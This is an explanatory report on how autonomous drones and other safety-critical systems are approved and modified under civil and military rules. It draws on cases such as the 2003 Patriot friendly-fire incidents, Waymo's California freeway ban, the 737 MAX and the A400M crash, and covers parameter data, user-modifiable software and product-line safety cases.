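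Military commanders weigh safety risks against the purpose of a mission. They may ask trained personnel to bear more risk than they would impose on passengers. They may warn other airspace users of a danger and then expect those who enter to accept it. Harm to hostile third parties may not count as a risk at all. The level of risk commanders accept can change from one mission to the next, even with the same aircraft.

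An army also weighs the possible loss of the vehicle. Suppose it needs to know whether enemy troops are waiting beside a road. It can send the survey drone, with a one in five chance of losing it, or a patrol, with a one in 50 chance of losing a soldier. Most commanders would send the drone. AIAA adds that an army may prefer a vehicle to be destroyed rather than let an adversary capture its technology, and that military buyers allow for some losses when they decide how many to order.

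Defence users may be willing to lose vehicles to the enemy, but not to poor workmanship, because a patrol can't use a drone that breaks down on the way out. AIAA expects robustness, durability and reliability to be the main concerns in the airworthiness of military aircraft, partly because maintenance may not be available where they operate.

Both sides also have trouble measuring the risk they accept. Safety engineers traditionally grade each hazard by severity and likelihood. AIAA considers severity grades still valid for autonomous systems but doubts that likelihood grades always are. An engineer can measure how long a pump lasts on average, but autonomous software may give the same answer every time in one situation and a drastically different one when the situation changes slightly. A commander who accepts a "one in five" risk of losing a drone may therefore be relying on an estimate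 that nobody can justify.

### How military users come to trust a machine

Researchers have studied what the public thinks of military autonomy far more than what soldiers think. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, names one notable exception, a survey of Australian officer cadets. Concerns about safety and accurate targeting reduced the cadets' trust, while lower operating costs mattered little to them. Krause expects that people in combat would rather have slower, less efficient equipment that always works than a new device that might not. Users will let a weak system make decisions it cannot handle if they trust it too much, and will leave a capable one unused if they trust it too little.

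Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people in British defence and security for an hour each for *Trust equals less death*. The group included helicopter pilots, an army major who had served in Afghanistan, a designer of autonomous submarines and an official from counter-terrorism policing. The researchers sorted the responses into three kinds of trust. Absolute trust is complete and unquestioning. Interactional trust is conditional and grows or shrinks with experience of the system. Self-based trust depends on people's own ability to understand the system and take control.

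Junior people in land forces, whose training teaches them to follow orders, tended towards absolute trust. Pilots tended towards self-based trust, because they needed to know what they could do if the system failed. People in technical, security and intelligence posts were mostly in between and kept evaluating the system as they used it. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard conclude that designers should not aim for absolute trust. They recommend giving clear explanations and prompt feedback, and involving users in design.

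One participant, who works with underwater vehicles, gains trust when a vehicle does exactly the same thing in the same surroundings, and loses it after "even the slight variations". Another would rather wean users off predicting every movement and have them trust the machine to achieve the intended result. If most soldiers resemble the first participant, an update every three days could destroy trust as fast as experience builds it. The maker of the survey drone might reduce this problem by keeping the drone's handling and emergency behaviour the same across versions while the recognition model changes.

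Some military vehicles are expensive and carry secret data, so their owners don't regard them as expendable and badly want them back. In a third answer, the submarine designer says trust includes confidence that "the kit will come back, whether or not the mission is completed".

Ten interviews cannot establish how common each kind of trust is, or whether rank or service causes it. The sample came through one partner organisation in one country. The researchers acknowledge that the three categories are their own, and people do not fit neatly into them. The researchers quote the army major under all three, and a participant with 23 years in the Air Force said, "I trust something because I'm told to." The study recorded what people said rather than how they behaved with a machine, and it had no civilian comparison group. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard caution that the high stakes of defence may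 affect trust differently from other work.

### Two friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode of its Patriot air defence system. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, which was designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to confuse, and the Army originally advised against using the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the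 1991 Gulf War because people cannot control every step of such a fast engagement. The results left the Army proud and, in Hawley's view, complacent. In 1992 he drafted a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence, but he could not persuade those responsible for the system and its training to be more cautious.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this partly to the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles. They were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat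 from Iraq.

The Tornado's identification transponder should have answered the battery's radio signal and marked the aircraft as friendly, but it had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the crew.

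Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Later in the war, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley believes the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

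The launchers responded to these settings as their designers intended. They could fire a missile without an operator's approval only when they were ready and the system was in automatic mode, so only that combination was dangerous. A test of every pair of settings would have included it, but the testers would have recorded a pass because firing was the specified response. A configurable system can meet its specification and still be dangerous if its users do not know which configuration it is in.

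Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, so the two mistakes made up 18% of them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the mistakes with the number of coalition flights, about 41,000, which gives roughly one friendly aircraft shot down per 20,000 flights. The mistakes were a large share of engagements because batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles. The board considered the batteries' largely automatic way of working better suited to a heavy missile attack, and recommended giving operators more control.

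The crews' over-trust was only part of the cause. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the operators' training did not include this information. Hawley concludes that the crews did what the Army had taught them to do. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, which often takes too long to obtain when a ballistic missile is incoming. In Hawley's judgement, this restriction effectively took Patriot out of combat.

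### Safer on average, but barred from the freeway

A civilian autonomous system needs the trust of many people who never chose to use it. Waymo's passengers can decline a freeway ride, but road workers cannot choose whether its cars drive past them, and they depend on a regulator for protection.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Other Waymo cars had entered work zones before, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police vehicle that was holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had first offered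 the public freeway rides just under a year earlier. The ban will remain until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis reported by Fortune. Waymo also says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

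The good average and the bar are compatible. If one mile in 100,000 passes an active closure, 270 million miles include only 2,700 miles of closures, and even very poor driving there would barely affect the average. The people at risk there are on foot beside fast traffic. Unlike human drivers, many of the cars also share the same software, so an error by one is likely to recur in others, as the three cars on Route 101 suggest.

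Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways may lead to more injuries if they also have far fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, because people will make some of those journeys in ordinary cars. The overall figure doesn't show whether they do, since it combines freeways with city streets. Analysts would need crash rates for freeways and an estimate of how often the cars enter closures.

The DMV's order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on city streets. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot went much further, since units could no longer fire on their own authority, even in self-defence. In both cases, authorities limited the system's use without waiting for new software.

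### Where the contrast weakens

Many military flights take place in peacetime, in airspace shared with civil aircraft. On these flights, the army needs nearly the same level of safety as a civilian operator. When it trains with its survey drone at home, the villagers nearby accept no more risk of a crash than they would from the power company's drone. Little is lost in a forced landing, so nobody has a good reason to bypass the motor's temperature limit.

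West and colleagues accept that permission for rapid modification should depend on the mission type and risk. But they warn against allowing it only in major conflicts, because forces would then enter a war without having learned how to do it. An army may therefore want to practise three-day updates at home, where its own citizens could be at risk, perhaps on a closed range or with changes that cannot affect the flight.

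Even in war, much of the danger is to people the army wants to protect. The airmen whom Patriot killed were what AIAA calls second parties, other users of the same airspace. A military that accepts losing a drone may still need very strong evidence that the drone will not collide with a friendly helicopter.

Civilians sometimes accept more risk than usual. AIAA mentions firefighting, hurricane relief and medical evacuation, where much of the added risk falls on the people on the mission rather than on other airspace users. After a storm, a power company might want to fly in winds above its normal limit to restore electricity to a hospital. Civil helicopters can also have emergency power ratings, which let a pilot briefly run one engine beyond its normal limits after the other fails. This resembles battleshort, except that the maker has tested the higher limit and the regulator has approved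 it in advance. Civilian operators can also face deliberate interference, since military jamming disrupts satellite navigation for airliners.

Some products, such as the Camcopter, serve both markets. The survey drone's maker could sell one drone with a peacetime configuration that meets civil expectations and a combat configuration that only a military commander can select. That would be cheaper than two separate designs, and the army could use the peacetime version for most of its training. But the F/A-18 accident shows the danger of relying on people to remember which mode is active. The drone would need to display its configuration clearly, and perhaps prevent takeoff from a home base in its combat configuration.

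What the drone's users need thus depends on the operation as well as on who owns it.

| | Power company, routine inspection | Army, training at home | Army, in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Mostly the company's choice | Fast enough to practise for war | One to three days, in response to the enemy |
| After losing radio contact | Return or land | Return or land | Continue the mission if possible, and avoid capture |
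| Safety interlocks | On | On, except in controlled tests | Commander may bypass some |
| People at risk | Bystanders, other aircraft | Bystanders, other aircraft | Troops, friendly aircraft, civilians nearby |
| Loss of the drone | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable for some missions |
| Who must trust it | Operators, regulator, public | Soldiers, military authority, public | Soldiers, commanders, allied forces |

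## What do civil and military rules require when a certified system is changed?

The survey drone's maker has written a new obstacle-avoidance module that both buyers want. With the old module, the drone stops when its laser scanner detects something ahead, then waits for the remote pilot. With the new one, it steers around the obstacle by itself. The code is the same for both buyers, but different people have to approve it for each, and they ask for different evidence.

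### Minor and major changes in civil aviation

If the drone has a full type certificate, American and European rules divide changes to its design into minor and major. Under section 21.93 of the US rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The European definition, in point 21.A.91, is almost the same but also covers noise and emissions.

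Neither definition mentions the amount of code. Rewriting the software that draws the drone's battery history might be a minor change, while changing one number that controls how hard the drone brakes would be major. The new module changes how the drone flies near obstacles, so adding it is a major change.

In the United States, a maker can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency any data. For a major change, the maker must give the FAA its test results and analyses and show that the changed drone meets the requirements. Another company that wants to sell the module as an add-on needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the modification and its effects on the original design. In Europe, EASA can approve a company as a design organisation after checking its engineering procedures. The company may then classify its own changes and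 approve the minor ones. EASA decides on major changes, though it can let an experienced organisation approve certain kinds.

The company that classifies a change saves time and money if it classifies the change as minor. Regulators supervise the company's procedures but do not check every decision.

Most of the old evidence remains valid after a major change. The applicant has to show that the change and the areas it affects comply, so the maker would repeat tests of braking and battery use but not of the frame's strength. However, under point 21.A.97 of the European rules, approval of a major change covers only the specific configurations on which the applicant makes the change. The power company plans to replace the laser scanner with a thermal camera, so the approval would not cover its drones if the maker has tested the new module only with the scanner.

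The maker may also have to meet newer rules than those the drone was originally certified under. In the US, a changed product must generally meet the requirements in force when the maker applies for approval of the change, unless the change is not significant. A change counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The new module would therefore be a significant change if the FAA certified the drone on the assumption that a person would always steer it around obstacles. The rule is more lenient for light aircraft, but the FAA can still apply newer requirements to the significantly changed part of the design.

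Misjudging the effects of a change can be fatal. In 2017, the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX by amending a type certificate that dated from 1967. The new aircraft included flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. After two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. It approved the revised software and other changes 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. That period included crash investigations and a review of the whole flight-control system, so an ordinary software change should take much less time.

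### The lighter route for small drones

The power company's drone probably has no type certificate. If its flights fall under SAIL IV, it has a design verification report from EASA, and the company has an operational authorisation from its national aviation authority. Under the EU's drone regulation, 2019/947, the operator must apply for an updated authorisation if it makes significant changes to the operation or to the safety measures listed in the authorisation.

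Whether the power company has to apply therefore depends partly on the wording of the original authorisation. If the authorisation lists "the drone stops and hovers when it detects an obstacle" as a safety measure, the new module removes that measure and the company must apply. If it lists only a height limit and a parachute, the company might reasonably conclude that nothing significant has changed. The maker would separately need to establish with EASA whether the verification report still covers the design. At SAIL III, where the maker can declare compliance itself, it would have to be sure its declaration was true of the new version.

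This route requires less work from the maker, but it can create more paperwork. A type certificate covers the design, while an authorisation covers a single operator. If 30 power companies fly the drone and all their authorisations mention stopping, one software update could lead to 30 applications.

### Military authorities choose their own criteria

Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart explain in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* that EU aviation law excludes military and state aircraft, so each country regulates the airworthiness of its own. National authorities tailor a shared set of European criteria, known as EMACC. These criteria are broad and qualitative, and each refers to existing civil and military standards that an applicant could use to meet it.

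EMACC was developed from an American handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, which defines airworthiness as a property of a particular configuration, flown within approved limits. Both documents are long lists of criteria for areas such as structures, propulsion, avionics and software. When a design changes, the authority and the maker can identify which criteria the change affects. Adding the obstacle-avoidance module would require them to reassess the criteria for flight control, sensors and software, but not those for structures unless the module needed a heavier computer.

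The army's authority could accept the civil tests for much of this, but it would still want to know how the module behaves in smoke or when an enemy hangs nets between trees. De Cacqueray and colleagues doubt that EASA's forthcoming specifications for AI will be enough for military aircraft. They expect that new military standards may have to cover robustness in combat, the importance of the mission and ethics.

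An approved function can be narrow. For example, the requirements for a hypothetical model that helps a tanker aircraft refuel others in flight cover only F-15 and F-16 fighters, in clear or cloudy skies, over sea or desert. If an air force wanted to refuel a third type of aircraft, or to fly over forest, it would be changing the requirements even if the tanker's software stayed the same. Its engineers would then need new pictures to train and test the model.

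### When a named person accepts the gap

Armed forces sometimes want to use equipment that does not meet every requirement. In Britain, the decision falls to a duty holder, a named person accountable for risks to life. The Ministry of Defence introduced this arrangement after the Haddon-Cave report of 2009, which examined the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft with 14 people aboard.

Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, describe how the Royal Navy divides responsibility for safety. Equipment authorities use a safety case to argue that a machine is "safe to operate", and the Naval Authority certifies it. Training authorities and commanding officers ensure that people "operate safely". Civilian motoring has a similar division, with a roadworthiness test for the car and a licence for the driver.

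A commanding officer can accept minor risks from equipment that does not comply. More senior duty holders decide on larger risks, and their rank determines how serious a risk to life they may tolerate. All of them must try to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British safety law means reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In an emergency, a commanding officer may deliberately break the rules without consent but must answer for it afterwards.

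Suppose a British unit wants the new module before the maker has tested it near wires in fog. The equipment team would record the missing evidence and look for ways to reduce the risk, such as forbidding flights in poor visibility or near roads. If the remaining danger was mainly to the drone, a commander might accept it. If the drone could fall on people, a more senior duty holder would have to decide, and might allow the module for 60 days on one operation while testing continued. Whoever approves the module is personally responsible for the decision to fly without the missing evidence, and can weigh the danger against what the troops stand to lose by waiting.

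Spayne and colleagues argue that this system works poorly for AI because the machine takes over part of the operator's job. A pilot used to decide how to pass a pylon, and a training authority could examine the pilot. That authority has no expertise in examining a model's training data, and equipment authorities cannot assess such a model with their usual software certificates. They therefore propose a third finding, "safe to operate itself safely", for which data specialists would examine the model and the data behind it.

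Under the proposal, a system would first receive interim accreditation for a specific environment. Full accreditation would follow a long record of consistently safe use, and the authority could withdraw it at any time. Spayne and colleagues were still testing the idea in interviews when they published it in 2024. The scheme would be hard to combine with frequent updates. A drone that changed every three days would never gain full accreditation if each new module restarted the interim period. Otherwise, its accreditation would rest partly on the record of software it no longer used.

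The Ministry of Defence also has a policy for AI, Joint Service Publication 936. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the version dated 13 November 2024 sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". A pilot could not approve each swerve around a branch in time, but could decide where the drone may swerve and where it must stop. The unit would need to set these limits before installing the module.

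### If the drone carries a weapon

The United States has additional rules for weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover an American survey drone that only takes pictures. It would apply if the US Army added a small missile to the drone. The drone would then be a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator selected each target or specific group of targets, and an autonomous weapon if it could select and attack targets by itself once activated.

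Both kinds must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests should give enough confidence that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or request operator input. Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly use new data to reprogram any AI. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must check that engineers can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive thus treats some adaptability as part of safety, because a faulty weapon stays dangerous until engineers correct it.

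Any change made after the initial operational tests must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The Department of Defense wants testers to use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and to look for new operating states. Each new or revised state needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon can move from one state to another may require operational tests of the whole system.

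The obstacle-avoidance module shows why. Suppose the armed drone can be travelling, stopped or attacking, which allows 3 × 2 = 6 transitions between states. The new module adds a fourth state, steering around an obstacle, which raises the number to 4 × 3 = 12. One of the new transitions is from steering to attacking. If the drone loses sight of its target for five seconds while steering around a barn, a civilian lorry might be in the target's place by the time the drone reaches the other side. Tests of the old module could not have included this case.

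The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites machine learning as an example of what could change a weapon's operating state and so require new tests. The directive does not specify how many tests are enough. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides much of that, so similar changes could receive very different amounts of testing.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. A modified weapon must repeat both reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A weapon retrained to recognise the same tanks under new camouflage might not need to repeat them, but one retrained to attack lorries as well probably would. Some defensive weapons are exempt if people supervise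 them, including those that protect a base from incoming missiles, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing rules, in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The review may be rare. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

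Retesting also depends on someone noticing the need for it. The directive requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

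### The order to update Directive 3000.09

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* described the revision as pending, and no version later than that of January 2023 appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished the revision without releasing it. It must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, but the committees need not publish what they receive. It is not publicly known whether a new version would change the rules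 on retesting.

The memorandum calls both for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for rigorous testing. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against a revision that shortened testing or reduced safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Testing can be faster without being reduced, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon learn from companies that test complex products repeatedly during development.

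Congress may settle part of the question. NOTUS reported in June that a Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. A House committee's version would extend the directive to AI that helps plan missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Another part of the memorandum affects unarmed drones too. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The survey drone's maker could not, for example, send its new module to the US Army's drones without that approval. The rule is mainly meant to stop a supplier or an enemy from disabling a system that troops need, so an official could approve an update under it without determining that the drone was safe to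 fly.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, has its own rules for high-risk AI. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so the exemption does not cover a system sold to both military and civilian customers.

The army's model for finding vehicles under camouflage nets is exempt from the Act if the maker sells it only to armed forces, but the obstacle-avoidance module is covered because the maker also sells it to power companies. Under Recital 24, which explains the exemption, such dual-use products fall within the Act and the provider is responsible for compliance. The army's use of the module for military purposes remains exempt. If the army later lent its drones to a civilian agency to search for flood victims, even for a week, that use would fall within the Act.

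The Act applies to drones mostly through aviation law. It requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes detailed rules under the EU's aviation safety regulation. EASA is preparing such rules, so the power company would meet the Act's requirements mainly by following EASA's rules. The army is exempt from the Act, but it must still comply with the law of war and satisfy its national airworthiness authority.

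### How the routes compare

The routes differ most in what happens when the maker cannot supply all the evidence.

| Route for the new module | Who decides | What happens if evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Civil type certificate | The regulator, because the change is major | The maker supplies it, or shows that other features make the drone equally safe |
| EU operational authorisation | The national authority, with EASA or the maker answering for the design | The operator can accept tighter limits, such as avoiding villages |
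| British military approval | The military authority, then a duty holder for any remaining risk | A sufficiently senior duty holder can accept the risk |
| US autonomous weapon | Testers, then three senior officials if the change is substantial | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review but not the tests |

All four let the maker reuse evidence about parts of the drone that the change does not affect, so a good change impact analysis is useful in each. A military authority can also draw on civil approvals, as the French Navy did with the Camcopter. It is harder for a civil regulator to draw on a military approval, because a duty holder may have accepted the module with known gaps that the regulator would still need filled.

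Published cases cannot show that military approval is generally faster than civilian approval, because few give dates for both the request and the approval, and those that do concern very different changes. California took more than six months in 2026 to approve Waymo's expansion, while Ukrainian drone units received retrained software within days in 2022. US regulators took 20 months to clear the 737 MAX to fly again after two fatal crashes.

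The maker can avoid some of the delay by working out early which changes customers are likely to want. If the original approval covers every clearance from 8 m to 15 m, the power company can change the clearance within that range without further approval.

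## How can users change settings without making a system unsafe?

The oldest method is to approve a product for a range of settings and then check each setting the user chooses against that range. If the survey drone's approved clearances run from 8 m to 15 m, the drone must reject 7 m, and the maker must have shown that 8 m is safe whatever the other settings are.

### Data files in aircraft software

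Most makers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues it as ED-12C. In its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts the standard as one way, though not the only one, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules.

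In DO-178C, a "parameter data item" is a set of values that the software reads from a separate file. Developers define the file's structure in advance, including which values it contains and the limits for each. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group run by RTCA and EUROCAE, explains the standard's two objectives for such files in *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022). The file must contain everything it should and nothing more, and each value must be correct and consistent with the others. For software at levels A to C, the maker must also show that its checks covered every element, because checkers could easily miss one in a large file.

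Manufacturers often fill in the file after certification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) describes an engine control computer with a pressure sensor whose errors could make the engine flame out. Each sensor differs slightly, so the factory measures it and loads a matching table of corrections. There could be thousands of tables, too many to assess in advance, so the certification evidence covers the table's size, the limits on its values, tests with one or more sample tables, and the plan for checking later ones. The factory then checks each new table during the product's acceptance test.

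Checking values against limits doesn't catch every error. In another of the Forum's examples, a flight control system uses data about how its controls are adjusted on a particular aircraft. The software rejects values outside the valid range, but a wrong value inside the range could still affect safety, so the aircraft manufacturer has to verify each data file. Similarly, if the power company means to enter 15 m for a line beside tall trees but types 12 m, the survey drone will accept it.

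One aircraft manufacturer writes a separate specification for every settings file. Its engineers check the specification by hand against the customer's order and a set of rules, including which settings can't be combined, then test the file in the new installation. Software can do some of this work, but if a tool fills in the file and nobody checks the result, the maker must first qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it is dependable enough to replace the check. A tablet app that writes the drone's settings file might need such evidence too.

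Zhong, Tan and colleagues (2025), certification specialists at China's civil aviation authority, report in *DO-178C-based parameter data item airworthiness certification strategy* that Chinese software makers often lack a clear strategy and enough evidence to meet these requirements. The specialists recommend certifying embedded data together with the software, and treating a stand-alone data file as a separate item with its own plan, development and verification.

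### What users may change by themselves

DO-178C also allows "user-modifiable software", which users may change within limits set at certification without a new review by the authority. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, data can qualify only if changing them does not adversely affect safety, the aircraft's operational capabilities or the crew's workload. The change must also leave the non-modifiable software and its protection mechanism intact.

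The standard requires this protection to keep a user's mistake from spreading. The maker must also show that users can change the modifiable part only by the means provided. On the survey drone, the limits of 8 m and 15 m could be stored in memory that only the maker can write to. When the app sends a new clearance, the flight software would compare it with those limits and keep the old value if the new one falls outside them. A corrupted file containing a clearance of 0.3 m would then have no effect.

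The names the power company gives its photographs would easily qualify as user-modifiable. The calibration data for the drone's motors would not, because a wrong value could cause a crash. The clearance from live wires would qualify only if the maker had shown, before certification, that every value the drone accepts is safe wherever customers may fly. The power company could then change the clearance in seconds.

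### Three engines without their data

Loading a file can fail even if every value in it is correct. The FAA circular tells makers to protect field-loaded software from corruption and partial loading, and to ensure its part number can be checked once it is on board.

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport aircraft crashed near Seville during a test flight before delivery, killing four of its six crew members. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* reported that the computers that run the engines need files called torque calibration parameters, which are different for each engine. Three of the four engines did not have these files.

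*Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes extracts that Reuters saw from the confidential Spanish investigation. Airbus workers had installed the engine software on the ground. The first attempt failed and wiped the data for three engines, and the next did not restore it. The pilots had no warning until the engines failed. Soon after takeoff, those engines froze at maximum power. Controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the crew reduced thrust, and the engines then locked at idle.

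Seven months before the Seville crash, the engine manufacturers had warned Airbus and EASA that installation errors could erase engine data without alerting technicians before takeoff. They were concerned about human error, but the failure was technical. The investigators still concluded that the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the installation process. Airbus and the engine manufacturers also disagreed about who should have installed the software. The A400M is a military aircraft with a civil certificate, and each side claimed authority under a different set of rules. Airbus attributed the crash to several factors and said it had since reviewed all its systems.

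A limit check doesn't work when the value is missing. Software that prevented an engine from starting without its calibration file would probably have kept the A400M on the ground. The survey drone's designers need to decide, for each file, whether the drone can fly without it. The drone should not be able to take off without its motor calibration, but it might safely fly without a pylon map if the pilot steers it by hand in an open field.

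### A separate safety case for each station

Railways go further than aircraft makers by writing a safety case for each site. A station's interlocking is the computer that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, such as routes that send two trains into the same platform. A manufacturer sells the same model of computer to many stations, and engineers load each one with data about its station's tracks, points and signals.

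EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, divides the evidence among three kinds of safety case. A generic product safety case covers the computer and its basic software, wherever a railway uses them. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as interlockings that follow one country's signalling rules. A specific application safety case covers a single installation, including the design of its data and how engineers built and installed it. An assessor who accepts the generic cases does not have to examine the computer's code again for every station.

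The generic cases also list conditions that each user must meet. For example, the manufacturer might require engineers to prepare the data with a particular tool and to test every route before trains run. The safety case for each station then has to show that its engineers met the conditions.

The data deserve this attention because wrong data make even a perfect computer dangerous. Suppose a route into platform 2 crosses track sections 5, 6 and 7, and the designer leaves section 7 out of the data. The computer could then clear the signal while a train is standing on that section. A station with 40 routes has 780 pairs, so testers can check every pair to see whether the computer blocks those that conflict.

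The survey drone's evidence could follow the same pattern. One safety case would cover the drone, another its use for inspecting power lines, and a short one for each region the map of pylons and no-fly areas. This would suit the power company, which might update a region's map twice a year, but the army loads new terrain and threat maps before every flight and could not wait for an assessor each time. It would need an approved procedure for checking maps, like the engine factory's procedure for checking correction tables.

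### One safety case for every variant

A generic railway product stays the same from station to station, but the survey drone's optional parts allow 1,024 variants, so writing a safety case for each would be impractical. In 2010, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed a single safety case for a whole product line, a family of products that share parts. Some branches of the safety argument correspond to optional parts, so an engineer who selects the parts for a product also selects the branches that apply to it.

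The maker has to work out which claims hold for every variant and which depend on the customer's choices.

| Claim about the survey drone | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| It will not take off without its motor calibration files | Every variant, because all share the same code |
| Its battery can power an emergency landing | Every variant, if the most demanding combination of parts passes |
| Its encrypted radio does not disturb satellite navigation | Only variants with that radio, which need their own tests |
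| It can safely fly 8 m from live wires | Only variants with the laser scanner |

In the last row, the power company wants to fly the drone 8 m from the wires instead of 15 m, and to replace its laser scanner with a thermal camera. At 15 m, the drone can rely on its map and satellite position, even if they are a few metres out. At 8 m, it needs the scanner to measure the distance to the wire. Either change could be safe alone, but a drone with both would fly close to live wires without being able to detect them.

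Researchers have looked for ways to find such conflicts without analysing every variant separately. In Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, "lifting" means redefining an analysis of one product so that it works on a whole product line. An ordinary analysis might answer that a drone can detect a wire at 8 m. The lifted analysis would answer that it can do so if it has the laser scanner. Let P be the design of the product line, c a customer's choice of parts and P|c the resulting drone. If f is the ordinary analysis and F the lifted one, F must satisfy

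F(P)|c = f(P|c)

for every permitted c. In other words, selecting one drone's answer from the lifted result must give the same answer as analysing that drone directly.

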